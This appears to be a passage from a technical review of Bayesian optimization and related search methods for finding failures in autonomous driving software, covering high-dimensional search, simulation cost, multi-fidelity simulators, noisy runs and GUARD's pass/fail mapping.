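| None | 8.5% | 4.74 m | 3.09 | 48.6% |
| 1 | 32.0% | 6.63 m | 3.18 | 45.9% |
| 2 | 33.5% | 7.21 m | 3.28 | 42.1% |
| 3 | 30.6% | 7.10 m | 3.38 | 39.2% |
| 4 | 28.4% | 7.36 m | 3.73 | 33.5% |
| 5 | 26.9% | 7.86 m | 4.62 | 30.5% |

The collision rate fell by 5.1 points, or about 21 scenes, as the number of actors rose from one to five. That drop alone could be due to chance, but the rate fell at every step after the second actor. A perfect search should lose almost nothing when actors are added, because it could leave the extra cars close to their recorded paths and reuse the best attack it had found with one car.

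Wang and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the finite number of trajectories they sampled for each actor, and that physically plausible candidates are harder to find when several actors move at once. Using the same query budget for five actors as for one would have the same effect, because five actors have five times as many variables. The paper gives only one budget for Bayesian optimization, 75 queries. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, but rerunning the five-actor search with several hundred queries would help distinguish them.

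The score may also have contributed. It adds the distance from the human path to the collision cost, so the search may have raised the score by pushing P3 off course instead of into another car. That distance rose by more than a metre between one actor and five. By the other measures in the table, the scenes became harder with each added actor, except for a small dip in distance at three actors. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of more complicated traffic.

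The black-box searches tested in KING also tended to do best with two cars. Hanselmann and colleagues explain that a second car makes it more likely that one is close enough to attack, but with four cars, the constraints on them outweigh this advantage. KING's own success rate fell steadily as cars were added, even though it has gradients for every variable. So constraints between the cars probably account for some of the black-box searches' difficulty with more cars, and the lack of information per variable for the rest.

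### Searching in fewer dimensions

If only a few combinations of the variables affect the score, a search can try to work with those combinations alone. Hutter and colleagues say that a function has effective dimension dₑ if it changes only along dₑ directions and stays constant along all others. Their algorithm, REMBO, doesn't need to know the directions. It draws a matrix A of random numbers with one row for each of the D original variables and d columns, and then runs Bayesian optimization over a short vector y:

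$$
x = A\,y, \qquad A_{ij}\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1), \qquad y\in\mathbb{R}^{d}
$$

If the number of search variables d is at least the effective dimension dₑ, then with probability 1 every score that some x reaches is also reached by some Ay. A search over 5 variables can therefore replace one over 160, provided that the effective dimension is at most 5.

Trajectories come close to meeting this condition. On a straight road, a car's position along the road at a given moment is its starting position plus a weighted sum of its accelerations, so many braking sequences lead to the same position. If the score depended only on the car's position along and across the road at three moments, about six combinations of the 160 variables would matter.

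The limits on the variables cause the difficulty. A car cannot brake arbitrarily hard, so REMBO sets any variable that exceeds its limit to that limit. To keep the best candidate within reach, the search has to allow fairly long vectors y. If each variable runs from −1 to 1 and the effective dimension is 5, the theorem's bound for an 80% chance of including the best candidate allows lengths up to 25. At that length, about 97% of the variables would be at a limit.

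This is harmless under the theorem's assumptions, because the variables that don't matter can take any value. But in a driving search, it would produce a car that switches at random between full throttle and full braking. The theorem on limits also assumes that the important directions are single variables. In a trajectory, they are weighted sums over many time steps, so that guarantee does not apply.

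The closest example to a driving test comes from Ghosh and colleagues, who simulated a car approaching an obstacle and found that compressing the 100 distance readings made the search less effective. One example with a simple controller is weak evidence, but it is consistent with this objection.

Low effective dimension also helps random sampling. Hutter and colleagues cite the argument that random points densely cover every low-dimensional subspace, whichever variables matter. Random sampling can therefore work well in a trajectory search with few important directions, which fits the tie in KING's experiments.

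A tester who understands the problem can choose the combinations of variables deliberately instead of at random. *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search in High-Dimensional Systems via Automatic Domain Selection* (2020) derives its linear embedding from the structure of a control problem and enlarges the search limits during the run if they are too tight. The paper tunes controllers rather than testing driving stacks. For a car, the equivalent would be to search over smooth patterns, such as steady braking described by its level and start time. Such patterns can miss some manoeuvres, as Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues found with theirs.

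### Adding up small models

Additive models keep all the variables but split them into small groups. The surrogate model is a sum of separate Gaussian processes, one for each group g:

$$
f(x)=\sum_{g} f_g(x_g), \qquad k(x,x')=\sum_{g}k_g(x_g,x'_g)
$$

If each group holds the acceleration and steering of one time step, each part of the model has only two variables. The correlation within a group at the average distance is then 0.51, whatever the number of steps. Querying one candidate still informs predictions for a distant one, as long as the two have similar values in some of the groups.

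The additive model assumes that groups of variables do not interact, but in traffic they do. Hard braking by the other car is harmless when it is 50 metres ahead but dangerous when it is 12 metres ahead, so the danger cannot be modelled as a braking term plus a gap term. Time steps also interact, because braking at the third second matters only if the car has changed lane by then.

Grouping the variables by actor is more promising, since distant cars often have little effect on each other. But it would miss failures like the one Zhu and colleagues found, in which one car blocked the ego vehicle from the side while another drove slowly ahead. AdvSim does not use additive models, and Wang and colleagues do not say whether they reconsidered that choice for five actors.

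Martin, Patrikar and Scherer (2025), in *AutoODD*, fit a separate Gaussian process to each category of a test description, such as weather or time of day. A language model proposes the combinations, and the Gaussian processes sometimes override it. On a classifier of coloured digits, the method found failures faster when one digit or one colour was missing from the training data than when ten random pairs of digit and colour were missing. They attribute this to patterns that the language model can exploit. The separate Gaussian processes would produce the same effect, because they can represent a digit or a colour that the classifier handles badly, but not a specific pair. They also tested the method on an aircraft detection system, but not on driving.

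### Smaller regions and longer length scales

A trust region confines the search to a small box around the best result so far. The box grows after improvements and shrinks after a series of failures, so the search can move towards better candidates and then refine them. Candidates inside the box are also more strongly correlated. With 160 variables and a length scale of 0.5, the typical correlation between random candidates is 0.59 in a box that covers a tenth of each variable's range, compared with 10⁻²³ across the whole space.

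A trust region makes the search local. Suppose a car's acceleration may range from −2 to 2 m/s², as in AdvSim, and the search picks a new value every quarter of a second. A trust region a tenth as wide as that range lets each acceleration vary by at most 0.4 m/s². Random changes within it largely cancel out, typically shifting the car by about 0.4 metres after five seconds. Shifts of this size are useful if the starting scene is already a near miss. If the nearest collision is 10 metres away, 75 queries allow few such moves, particularly because the search needs several queries to choose each direction. AdvSim's projection would also make a trust region less effective, because it weakens the effect of small steps.

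Using longer length scales is a simpler change. The correlation between random candidates stays constant if the length scale grows with the square root of the number of variables. A length scale of 0.5 for 5 variables corresponds to 1.1 for 24 and 2.8 for 160. A tester can build this scaling into the prior distribution over length scales. Frazier describes using such a prior as one remedy for searches with few data.

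A length scale of 2.8 implies that no single variable matters much. Moving one variable across its whole range leaves a correlation of 0.94 with the original candidate, so the model predicts a large change in score only when many variables change together. This is often reasonable for the acceleration in one quarter-second interval, but it is wrong for steering in the first half second, when a small change moves the car most of a lane. A separate length scale for each variable could capture the difference, but 75 queries are too few to estimate 160 length scales reliably.

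Even if the assumption holds, the amount of data limits what the model can learn. Such a model is close to linear over the permitted range, with one slope for each variable. If the score were linear, 75 random queries over 160 variables would capture on average a little under half of the squared length of the slope vector. KING's 87 simulations with four cars would capture about 13%. This is enough to give the search a useful direction but not to show where the failures lie.

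None of the driving searches described so far is reported to use trust regions or length scales that grow with dimension. Both would be easy to add to a repeat of KING's comparison, since they change only the surrogate model and the choice of candidates.

### Searching over goals in a traffic simulator

Driving researchers have also reduced the number of variables by letting a learned traffic model generate the motion. *Test Automation for Interactive Scenarios via Promptable Traffic Simulation* (Mondelli, Li and colleagues, 2025) searches only over the point that another car tries to reach. The point has two coordinates, so each such car adds two variables however long the scene lasts.

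ProSim, a traffic simulator trained on recorded driving, encodes the map and the starting positions, combines them with the goal and produces a driving policy for each car. The policy chooses the car's next movement based on the current positions of everyone in the scene, so the other car reacts to the ego vehicle. At each step, the planner under test replaces ProSim's plan for the ego vehicle, which makes the test closed-loop.

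The planner continuously recalculates its path to reach its goal as fast as possible without a collision, assuming that other cars stay in their lanes at constant speed. In the test, the ego vehicle had to move one lane to the right on a highway, and a second car started in front of it, to its front right or behind it. The search used a Matérn kernel and the upper confidence bound, and its score was the smallest distance between the cars. Mondelli and colleagues compared 75 queries with 75 goals from Sobol sampling, which spreads points evenly over the range.

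| Second car's start | Collisions, Sobol sampling | Collisions, Bayesian optimization | Average closest distance, Sobol sampling | Average closest distance, Bayesian optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In front | 0% | 16% | 2.72 m | 1.91 m |
| Front right | 12% | 35% | 3.01 m | 1.84 m |
| Behind | 3% | 21% | 4.22 m | 1.98 m |

In a search over two variables, Bayesian optimization found 12, 26 and 16 collisions from three starting positions of the second car, while a sampling baseline found 0, 9 and 2. This is one of the clearer improvements over sampling in driving, but the evidence is limited to one planner and apparently one search for each starting position. Sampling found no collisions only when the second car started in front, so a tester who wanted just one failure needed Bayesian optimization only in that case.

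The collisions may also come from only a few faults. When the second car was in front or to the front right, the search found that the planner would hit it if that car braked. When the second car was behind, the search found that the planner ignored it as it overtook and merged ahead. Mondelli and colleagues report that the search produced about as much variety in the cars' paths as sampling did, but they measured this over all episodes, not over the collisions alone.

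The small search space depends on what the simulator has learned. Mondelli and colleagues assume that the danger comes from not knowing where other drivers want to go, so their search cannot cover drunk, distracted or panicking drivers. They add that such simulators are good at likely behaviour but poor at behaviour outside their training data, and that this unusual behaviour is a significant cause of accidents. They propose combining learned simulators with explicit models of driver behaviour. Realism is also in doubt because the team ran ProSim, without further training, on maps converted from a different format than the one it was trained on.

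Reducing the number of search variables makes the search easier but can exclude the perturbations that cause failures. In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019) painted black lines on roads in the CARLA simulator and searched for patterns that made a camera-driven network crash or leave its lane. Right turns were easy to disrupt, but the team found patterns that disrupted straight driving only after giving the search more variables and replacing random and grid search with Bayesian optimization. The result doesn't show how much each change contributed, but a search confined to the original patterns might have suggested that the network was safe on straight roads.

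## Limits set by the number of simulations

A larger search space needs more simulations, and how many a tester can run depends mainly on how long each one takes. In the driving studies described here, a simulation takes anywhere from about a second to well over an hour.

### What 75 queries cost

Wang and colleagues report that one AdvSim search of 75 queries takes 0.06 GPU-hours, or about 3 seconds per query. Running one search on each of their 4,362 scenes (3,953 for training and 409 for validation) takes about 327,000 queries and 260 GPU-hours for each stack, or a little over a day on ten GPUs.

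Closed-loop simulation takes much longer. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) reports measured times for two research systems. Autoware Mini, an open-source stack, needed about 30 seconds per test in CARLA. FrenetiX, a motion planner, needed about 320 seconds in BeamNG.tech, a simulator that models how car bodies deform. The table applies AdvSim's budget to these times, to Adv3D's closed-loop lidar and to Seyam and colleagues' rendered camera videos. It assumes one machine running one test at a time. The hardware differs between studies, so only the orders of magnitude are comparable.

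| Simulation | Time per query | One search of 75 queries | All 4,362 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvSim, edited lidar, open loop | 3 s | 4 min | 11 days |
| Autoware Mini in CARLA | 30 s | 38 min | 114 days |
| FrenetiX in BeamNG.tech | 320 s | 6.7 h | 3.3 years |
| Adv3D, closed-loop lidar | 12 min | 15 h | 7.5 years |
| Seyam and colleagues, six-camera video | 1.4 h | 4.4 days | 52 years |

A hundred machines would cut the 3.3 years to 12 days but the 52 years only to about six months. A tester who needs rendered video can therefore search at most a few dozen scenes, and choosing those scenes well probably matters more than choosing the search method.

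### Splitting the budget

AdvSim uses 20 of its 75 queries for initial tests. Too few initial tests would leave the model with too little data to guide the later queries well, and too many would make the search mostly random sampling. By the rule of thumb mentioned earlier, a search with 16 variables needs between 32 and 80 initial tests, and 80 is more than AdvSim's total number of queries.

Length scales are the hardest quantities to estimate from a small number of tests. Two tests provide information about a length scale only if their scores are noticeably correlated, and with 16 variables few pairs are. The accuracy of the best possible estimate can be approximated with the Fisher information, a standard method, assuming that the tests are placed at random and the true length scale is half of each variable's range. If all 16 variables share one length scale, 20 tests determine it to within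 a factor of about 1.7. If each variable has its own, even 75 tests determine each one only to within a factor of about five, and 20 tests leave them practically undetermined. In the five-variable cut-in, a pair of random tests provides roughly 140 times as much information about each length scale as a pair does with 16 variables.

A tester with 75 queries and 16 variables can fit either one length scale shared by all the variables or a separate one for each. A shared length scale ignores that early steering matters far more than late steering, and separate ones would be mostly guesswork. Tu and colleagues could fit separate length scales because they had five variables and 200 initial tests.

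The exact split between initial samples and guided queries may matter less than the total number of simulations. In *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Simulation Based Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Osikowicz, McMinn and colleagues varied the initial share of their budget from 5% to 20% and found no significant difference in the result. They attribute this to the surrogate rating most candidates alike when it has little data, which makes the early guided queries close to random. Their surrogate was a random forest, though, which has no length scales to fit, so the finding may not carry over to Gaussian processes.

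### The time the surrogate takes

Fitting an exact Gaussian process to n queries requires factorizing the n × n matrix K, which takes about n³/3 multiplications and memory for n² numbers. That is about 140,000 multiplications for 75 queries, which take a computer well under a millisecond, and 330 billion for 10,000 queries. A single model of all 327,000 AdvSim queries would need about 860 gigabytes just to store K. AdvSim avoids this by starting a new model for every scene.

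Fitting length scales repeats the factorization for every value the software tries. If the search also refits after each query, total fitting time grows with the fourth power of the number of queries, so doubling the queries multiplies the fitting time by 16. Approximations summarize the data from n queries with a smaller set of m points, which reduces the computation to about nm². With 10,000 queries and 200 summary points, that is about 800 times less computation than the exact method. But the summary blurs detail between its points, which may include a narrow failure region.

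In practice, other steps can take longer than the factorization. Hanselmann and colleagues measured 1.73 seconds per iteration for Bayesian optimization and 1.38 for random search. Factorizing the matrix for only about 100 queries cannot account for the extra 0.35 seconds. The overhead grew with the number of perturbed cars, by about one millisecond per search variable. It probably comes from the search for the candidate with the highest acquisition value, because each step of that search has to adjust every variable.

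Osikowicz and colleagues measured training times of 16.6 seconds for their random forest and 7.5 seconds for a Gaussian process on a data set of 4,000 results. They call the forest's extra time negligible next to simulation, but it may not be in their own experiments, where more than 300,000 simulations took a little over 300 hours, or about 3.6 seconds each. The model trains faster during a search, which holds at most 600 results, but their budget counts only simulations, so the comparison ignores the model's time.

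### Running queries in parallel

Standard Bayesian optimization picks one query at a time, but a tester with several machines wants to run several at once. Running the candidates with the highest acquisition values wastes machines, because these candidates tend to be similar. In the worked example with an exploration multiplier of 3, the two candidates with the highest values were braking at 6 m/s² and at 5 m/s², which are almost the same test.

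A Gaussian process allows a simple way around this, because its uncertainty depends on where the tests lie and not on their scores. The search can assume the predicted score for a test that is still running, update the model and choose the next test. Assuming a score of 0.34 for the test at 6 m/s² lowers the upper confidence bound at 5 m/s² from 1.88 to 0.99. The bound at 2 m/s² falls only from 1.78 to 1.62, so another machine would test gentle braking while the first test runs.

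Batches shorten the wait but don't reduce the computing time, and they make the search somewhat less efficient because it has fewer real scores when it chooses each test. Batches also weaken the case for Bayesian optimization. AdvSim's genetic algorithm needed far more queries than Bayesian optimization, but it tested 32 candidates at a time, so with 32 machines per scene it would finish in 50 rounds. Bayesian optimization would need 56 rounds, one for the initial tests and one for each guided query, and NES would need 20.

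With thousands of scenes, the tester can give each machine its own scene and keep every search sequential, with no loss of efficiency. Batches are useful when a single search takes days, as it would with rendered video. None of the driving studies described here compares batch sizes for Bayesian optimization, so it is unknown how many failures batching misses.

### Stopping early

A tester who needs only one failure per scene can stop at the first one. KING ends a simulation as soon as the ego vehicle collides, or when a perturbed car leaves the road or hits another perturbed car. Random sampling solved half of KING's scenarios within about 5% of the time limit, and a tester could spend the remaining time on harder scenes. AdvSim runs all 75 queries in every scene because it searches for the worst trajectory. With P3, 32% of scenes end in a collision, so stopping at the first collision would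 save time in at most those scenes.

Stopping a run that has not yet failed is riskier than stopping one that has. If the cars are drifting apart after eight seconds and have come no closer than 6 metres, the closest distance over the full run is at most 6 metres. The model should treat 6 as an upper limit, since recording it as the exact value may make the scenario look safer than it is. Failures can also come late. Three-quarters of the collisions in AdvSim's scenes happen after the third second of the plan, so stopping every run at three seconds would save two-fifths of the simulated driving but miss those collisions.

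### Reusing results from an earlier version

A new release of a stack usually behaves much like the previous one, so old results are worth keeping. Running the previous release's worst scenarios first is the way to use them that takes the fewest simulations. Wang and colleagues tested a similar approach by running the scenes they had made for each stack on the other three. The table shows the share of scenes with a collision within five seconds.

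| Scenes | NMP | PLT | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scenes | 14.5% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| Made for IL | 17.1% | 9.5% | 6.8% |
| Made for NMP | 42.2% | 14.5% | 14.0% |
| Made for PLT | 21.5% | 31.6% | 13.1% |
| Made for P3 | 24.2% | 22.2% | 32.0% |

For PLT, the scenes made for P3 gave about half the increase of a full search, with one query per scene instead of 75. Scenes made for IL, the weakest stack on the original scenes, were no better for PLT and P3 than the unchanged recordings. Two releases of one stack should have more in common than these four designs do, except where engineers have fixed faults that the old scenes exposed, as when P3 dropped from 32.0% to 17.7% on its old scenes after retraining.

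The old scores can also go into the surrogate model, but not as if the new stack had produced them. If the old version failed at a 12-metre gap and the new one brakes in time, a model that treats both results as coming from the same stack will contain conflicting scores for the same scenario. The model has to learn how far the old results still apply. Searches that combine fast and slow simulators likewise have to learn how far results from one apply to the other.

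### Mixing cheap and expensive simulators

A cheap simulator might update the world less often or leave out the sensors. The idea of multi-fidelity search is to use it for exploring and to reserve the expensive simulator for promising candidates. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022), in *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, applied it to the search for failures. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024), in *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, extended the method to three levels of simulator and to driving. The model links the robustness ρ at level i to the robustness at the cheaper level below it:

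$$
\rho^{i}(e) = \eta_i\,\rho^{i-1}(e) + \rho^{i}_{\text{gap}}(e)
$$

Here e is a scenario, ηᵢ is a constant, and ρ_gap is a separate Gaussian process that models the faster simulator's error. For each scenario and simulator, the search estimates how much a run would reduce uncertainty about the location of the worst failure, divides this by the simulator's run time, and runs the combination with the highest value. Suppose a full run would remove 0.30 units of uncertainty in 30 seconds and a fast run 0.08 units in 2 seconds. The fast run removes 0.04 units per second and the full run 0.01, so the search chooses the fast run. Once a fast run would remove only 0.01 units, the search switches to the full simulator.

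The benefit of adding a fast simulator depends on how well its scores correlate with the full simulator's. If the correlation is 0.9, unlimited fast runs can remove 81% of the variance in the full simulator's score. If it is 0.5, they can remove 25%, and runs of the full simulator must resolve the other 75%.

The 2024 paper tested three driving tasks with a small network that chooses between actions such as "accelerate" and "move left". On the highway, the search set nine starting speeds and distances. Shahrooei and colleagues report that mixing simulators found failures with less computation than Bayesian optimization on the full simulator alone, and that it also beat a trust-region method and a search guided by an expert's guess about where failures lie. The 2022 paper reports similar performance to ordinary Bayesian optimization with much less computation.

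Their simulators are a weak model of the choice a driving tester faces. The full highway simulator updates 15 times per second with 25 cars, and the faster one updates 11 times per second with 23 cars and noisy sensors. These differences should save perhaps a third of the time, but the full simulator took 14.5 times as long in measurements. Runs in the faster simulator may have ended sooner, for example in a crash. In the merging task, the "high-fidelity" simulator is the one with the most aggressive drivers, which changes the traffic but doesn't make the simulation more accurate.

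Shahrooei and colleagues calculate the cost ratio by multiplying the ratio of the two simulators' running times by the cosine similarity between their trajectories, so that an inaccurate simulator gets less credit for its speed. But cosine similarity barely changes when two trajectories hundreds of metres long differ by one metre, and one metre can separate a near miss from a collision.

### Lower frame rates in MetaDrive

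Osikowicz and colleagues lower the simulator's frame rate to reduce computation. Their method, MFBO-Drive, tests a driving network in the open-source simulator MetaDrive at 10, 20, 30 or 60 frames per second, which count as 1, 2, 3 and 6 units of computation. The score falls from 1 towards 0 as the vehicle leaves its lane, fails to finish the route or collides. In 92.5% of 1,000 random scenarios, the score changed by less than 0.05 from one frame rate to the next.

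Each scenario is a list of 461 numbers that describes the road and up to 40 other vehicles. A Gaussian process trained on these lists had an R² of −20.7, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. But the team used the software's default settings and did not tune any model. Those settings leave the inputs unscaled and the length scale fixed, which could easily make the model predict zero almost everywhere. Such a model would have about the same R² if the average score were 4.5 standard deviations above zero.

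The random forest reached 0.83, but this may overstate its performance because the data included every scenario at all four frame rates. If the team split the data by run instead of by scenario, nearly every test scenario also appeared in the training data at another frame rate.

MFBO-Drive picks the scenario with the highest upper confidence bound at 60 frames per second, then runs it at the lowest frame rate at which the model predicts nearly the same score. It is meant to use the full rate anyway with a probability of 10%, because in early tests the search otherwise relied too heavily on low-frame-rate runs and settled on misleading results.

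The budget was 600 units, enough for 100 full-rate runs, of which the first 60 went to random tests. Over 50 repeated searches from a pool of 100,000 scenarios, Osikowicz and colleagues measured how far the worst scenario found was from the worst in the pool. Averaged over the whole search, MFBO-Drive did 36.7% better than random search and 16.8% better than Bayesian optimization at the full rate. The table compares MFBO-Drive with full-rate Bayesian optimization at different points in the search.

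| Units spent | 100 | 200 | 300 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that MFBO-Drive is ahead | 68% | 60% | 53% | 48% |
| p-value | 0.002 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

MFBO-Drive's lead is significant only at the first of these points, after the equivalent of 17 full-rate runs, and has disappeared by 600 units. Part of the lead comes from the number of random tests. MFBO-Drive picks frame rates at random in this phase, so each test uses 3 units on average, and it starts with about 20 scenarios while its rival starts with 10. The lower-rate runs help a tester who has the budget for only 20 full-rate runs, but they made no measurable difference to the result at 100.

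The comparison with random search is also relevant to the limit of 20 variables. MFBO-Drive still clearly outperformed random search at 600 units (p = 0.001) with 461 variables, though many of these were placeholders for absent vehicles. An earlier draft by Osikowicz and colleagues has the same title and main results, so the two count as one experiment.

### Predicting when the cheap simulator is enough

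Sorokin and colleagues tested mixed simulation on a more complete driving stack, using evolutionary search instead of Bayesian optimization. They ran 592 scenarios in both a fast and a slow simulator and trained a classifier to predict whether the two would give the same pass or fail result. The search uses the fast simulator for a scenario only if the classifier predicts agreement.

The two simulators gave the same result in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, but that result was nearly always a pass. Both reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. According to the paper, the simulator that needs less compute detected 11% of the real failures for Autoware Mini and 25% for FrenetiX. The table gives averages over six searches and counts only failures confirmed by the simulator that needs more compute.

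| | Pedestrian crossing | Cut-in | Highway lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| System under test | Autoware Mini | Autoware Mini | FrenetiX |
| Search time | 3 h | 2.5 h | 6 h |
| Seconds per test, cheap / expensive | 16 / 30 | 15 / 28 | 80 / 320 |
| Failures, cheap simulator only | 17 | 0 | 6 |
| Failures, expensive simulator only | 76 | 129 | 16 |
| Failures, SimFusion | 247 | 177 | 44 |

SimFusion's gains are large, but faster tests don't fully explain them. In the cut-in, it ran slightly fewer tests than the search that used only the slower simulator (305 against 320) and still found 38% more failures. It led a version that chose the simulator at random, without the classifier, by only 17% for Autoware Mini and 22% for FrenetiX. So in the pedestrian test, most of the gain over the slower simulator came from using both simulators. The paper's claim that its gains come from the classifier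 is too strong. The time limits also exclude the runs that confirmed each failure.

Collecting the classifier's training data took 7.4 hours for the pedestrian test. Spread over six searches, this raises SimFusion's time per failure from 44 to 62 seconds, compared with about 142 seconds for the slower simulator alone. With a single search, SimFusion would take about 152 seconds per failure and save no time. A new version of the stack may also require new training data.

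When the team reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the low-compute simulator, 20% failed in the high-compute one for the pedestrian test and 16% for FrenetiX. Low-compute runs can help find failures, but a pass in them is therefore weak evidence of safety.

### When identical runs give different results

A simulator may return a different score for the same scenario, for example because two programs exchange messages in a different order. To prevent this, Osikowicz and colleagues chose MetaDrive partly because earlier work had found it free of unintended randomness, fixed the random seeds and restarted the simulator after each run. When they ran 9,729 scenarios twice at the full frame rate, 1.52% of them, or about 148, still gave different results. They compared the scores to five significant digits, so the percentage measures how often runs differed but not by how much.

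Adding a noise variance to the diagonal of K means the Gaussian process's predicted scores no longer have to match every result exactly. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, one run leaves an uncertainty of 0.29 at the tested point and four runs leave 0.15. Halving the uncertainty takes about four times as many simulations.

This noise term assumes that every run varies by a similar amount, which doesn't fit MetaDrive's pattern. Suppose 1.52% of scenarios change their closest distance by 4 metres between runs, because the planner brakes in one and changes lane in the other, and the rest never change. Averaged over all scenarios, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.35 metres, which is too high for almost every scenario and far too low for the few that change. The unstable scenarios probably lie where the stack is close to switching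 from one manoeuvre to another, which is also where testers expect failures.

Noise also exaggerates the best result. If 75 scenarios were equally dangerous, the highest of their scores would on average be about 2.4 noise standard deviations above the true value. A search that reports the highest single score will tend to report one inflated by noise, so choosing the candidate with the highest predicted mean is safer.

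If every scenario ran twice, 75 queries would cover only 37 scenarios. Running a nearby scenario is often more useful than a repeat, because a cut-in at 12.1 metres gives almost as much information about 12 metres and also tests something new. Repeats are worthwhile at the end, for the few failures that engineers will work on. If a failure does not recur in five reruns, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it happens in less than about 45% of runs. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 reruns without a failure. Those reruns would take half an hour in CARLA, at 30 seconds each, and more than five hours in BeamNG.tech.

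## Finding many failures and estimating how common they are

Engineers can start to repair a failure once it recurs in reruns, but they still need to know what else makes the stack fail and how often each failure would happen in traffic. A search for the worst scenario helps little with either, because after finding one severe crash it spends most of its tests close to that crash.

Suppose the stack in the cut-in has two faults. It brakes too late for gaps between 11 and 14 metres, with failure scores around 1.0, and it misjudges very slow lane changes, with scores around 0.7. After a test has scored 1.0, expected improvement rewards only scores above 1.0. A candidate near that crash, with a predicted score of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.1, has an expected improvement of 0.020. For a slow lane change with a predicted score of 0.7 and the same standard deviation, the expected improvement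 is 0.00004. The first value is about 500 times larger, so the search keeps trying small variations on the 12-metre gap and rarely tests slow lane changes.

*Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues, 2024) reports the same problem with another adaptive method, the cross-entropy method, which settled on a subset of the failures. This method draws tests from a normal distribution and moves the distribution towards the most dangerous results. The researchers, who work at the robotaxi company Waymo, used it to look for near-accidents among 44,911 recorded traffic scenes. By its third batch, the scenes it picked had an average time to collision of 2.2 seconds, against 4.5 seconds for scenes picked at random. Yet it led them to only 9.6% of all the near-accidents in the collection, while a Gaussian process fitted to the random scenes led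 them to 36.8%.

Testers can find different failures by excluding each failure region and searching again, as Gangopadhyay and colleagues do, or by keeping the best attack for each timing and angle of contact, as Seyam and colleagues do. Both approaches require testers to decide what makes two failures different. Mapping the whole search space avoids that decision and also shows where the stack is safe. *Accelerated safety evaluation of automated vehicles using modified Bayesian optimization* (2026) calls well-defined safety boundaries essential for safe deployment.

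### GUARD: a map of passes and failures

Tu and colleagues built GUARD to produce such a map. It fits a Gaussian process to a safety measure, here the smallest distance to another vehicle during the run, so low values are dangerous. A run passes if this distance is at least a threshold c, which they set to 1 metre. For every candidate x, the model gives the probability of a pass:

$$
P(\text{pass at } x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)-c}{\sigma(x)}\right)
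$$

GUARD marks x as a pass if its probability of passing is at least 0.7, as a fail if its probability of failing is at least 0.7, and as unknown otherwise. Raising this threshold leaves more of the space unknown.

To draw the map accurately, the search needs tests near the boundary between passing and failing. It gains little from measuring how bad a certain crash is, or how safe a distant car is. GUARD therefore picks the candidate with the highest value of the Straddle rule:

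$$
h(x) = \lambda\,\sigma(x) - \lvert \mu(x) - c \rvert
$$

The first term favours uncertain candidates and the second penalizes distance from the threshold. The team set λ to 0.5. The following example applies the rule to made-up predictions for four cut-ins.

| Cut-in | Predicted smallest distance | Standard deviation | Mean − 1 s.d. | Straddle value | Chance of a pass | Mark on the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
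| A | 0.1 m | 0.3 m | −0.2 | −0.75 | 0.1% | Fail |
| B | 0.9 m | 0.4 m | 0.5 | 0.10 | 40% | Unknown |
| C | 1.6 m | 0.8 m | 0.8 | −0.20 | 77% | Pass |
| D | 6.0 m | 1.5 m | 4.5 | −4.25 | over 99.9% | Pass |

A worst-case search that ranks candidates by the mean minus one standard deviation would run A, which is almost certain to crash. Straddle runs B, the only candidate not yet classified as a pass or a failure. The table also shows that a threshold of 0.7 is lenient, since C is classified as a pass despite a 23% predicted chance of failing.

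With λ at 0.5, the rule explores very little on its own. Candidate D would need a standard deviation of more than 10 metres to outrank B. GUARD therefore runs its first 200 tests where the uncertainty is greatest, then targets the boundary with the other 800.

The evaluation used ten scenarios, including cut-ins, merges and a braking lead vehicle, with five variables each. The planner was PLT, the modular planner that AdvSim also tested. Scripted actors carried out the dangerous manoeuvres in a closed-loop simulator, and the background traffic reacted. Each method had 1,000 tests per scenario, and the results are averages over five trials.

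All the baselines divide the space into bins and assume that every test in a bin has the same outcome. Grid search uses four values per variable. Two-way testing covers every combination of values for each pair of variables, and three-way testing does the same for each trio. HiddenGems also searches for the boundary, but it uses fixed bins, while the conformal inference method chooses its bin sizes as it runs. In the table, a false pass is a failing point marked as a pass.

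| Method | Share of space marked pass or fail | Share of failures found | False passes among predicted passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search | 87.7% | 25.0% | 18.9% |
| Two-way testing | 92.2% | 24.3% | 18.2% |
| Three-way testing | 92.4% | 22.5% | 20.9% |
| HiddenGems | 72.8% | 14.8% | 16.0% |
| Conformal inference | 89.6% | 16.6% | 23.8% |
| GUARD | 94.3% | 58.9% | 5.9% |

GUARD does much better than the five baselines, but the baselines are weak. The published averages imply that failures fill roughly a fifth of the search space, so a map that marked everything as a pass would have a false-pass rate of about 20%. None of the baselines does much better than this. GUARD's rate is 5.9%, which still means that about one in 17 points it marks as passing is a failure. By the same rough calculation, GUARD marks a quarter of the failing region as passing and leaves another sixth unknown.

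With failures this common, random sampling would find one within a handful of runs. Unlike tests of a mature stack, these experiments therefore measure how well a method outlines failures that are easy to find.

The Straddle rule accounts for only part of the gain. With the same Gaussian process, the three worst-case rules described earlier came within 10 points of Straddle's 58.9%, and the spread between trials was about five points. Tu and colleagues suggest that the rules perform similarly because the failure regions are small, so even the worst crash is near a boundary.

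To see how the methods scale, the team repeated the comparison with one to five variables free and the rest fixed, keeping the number of bins similar. The baselines did well with one or two free variables, where the bins are narrow, but their accuracy fell much further than GUARD's as more variables were freed. Increasing the number of tests from 200 to 1,000 raised both GUARD's accuracy and its coverage. The baselines also covered more of the space, but their accuracy barely improved because it is limited by the bin size.

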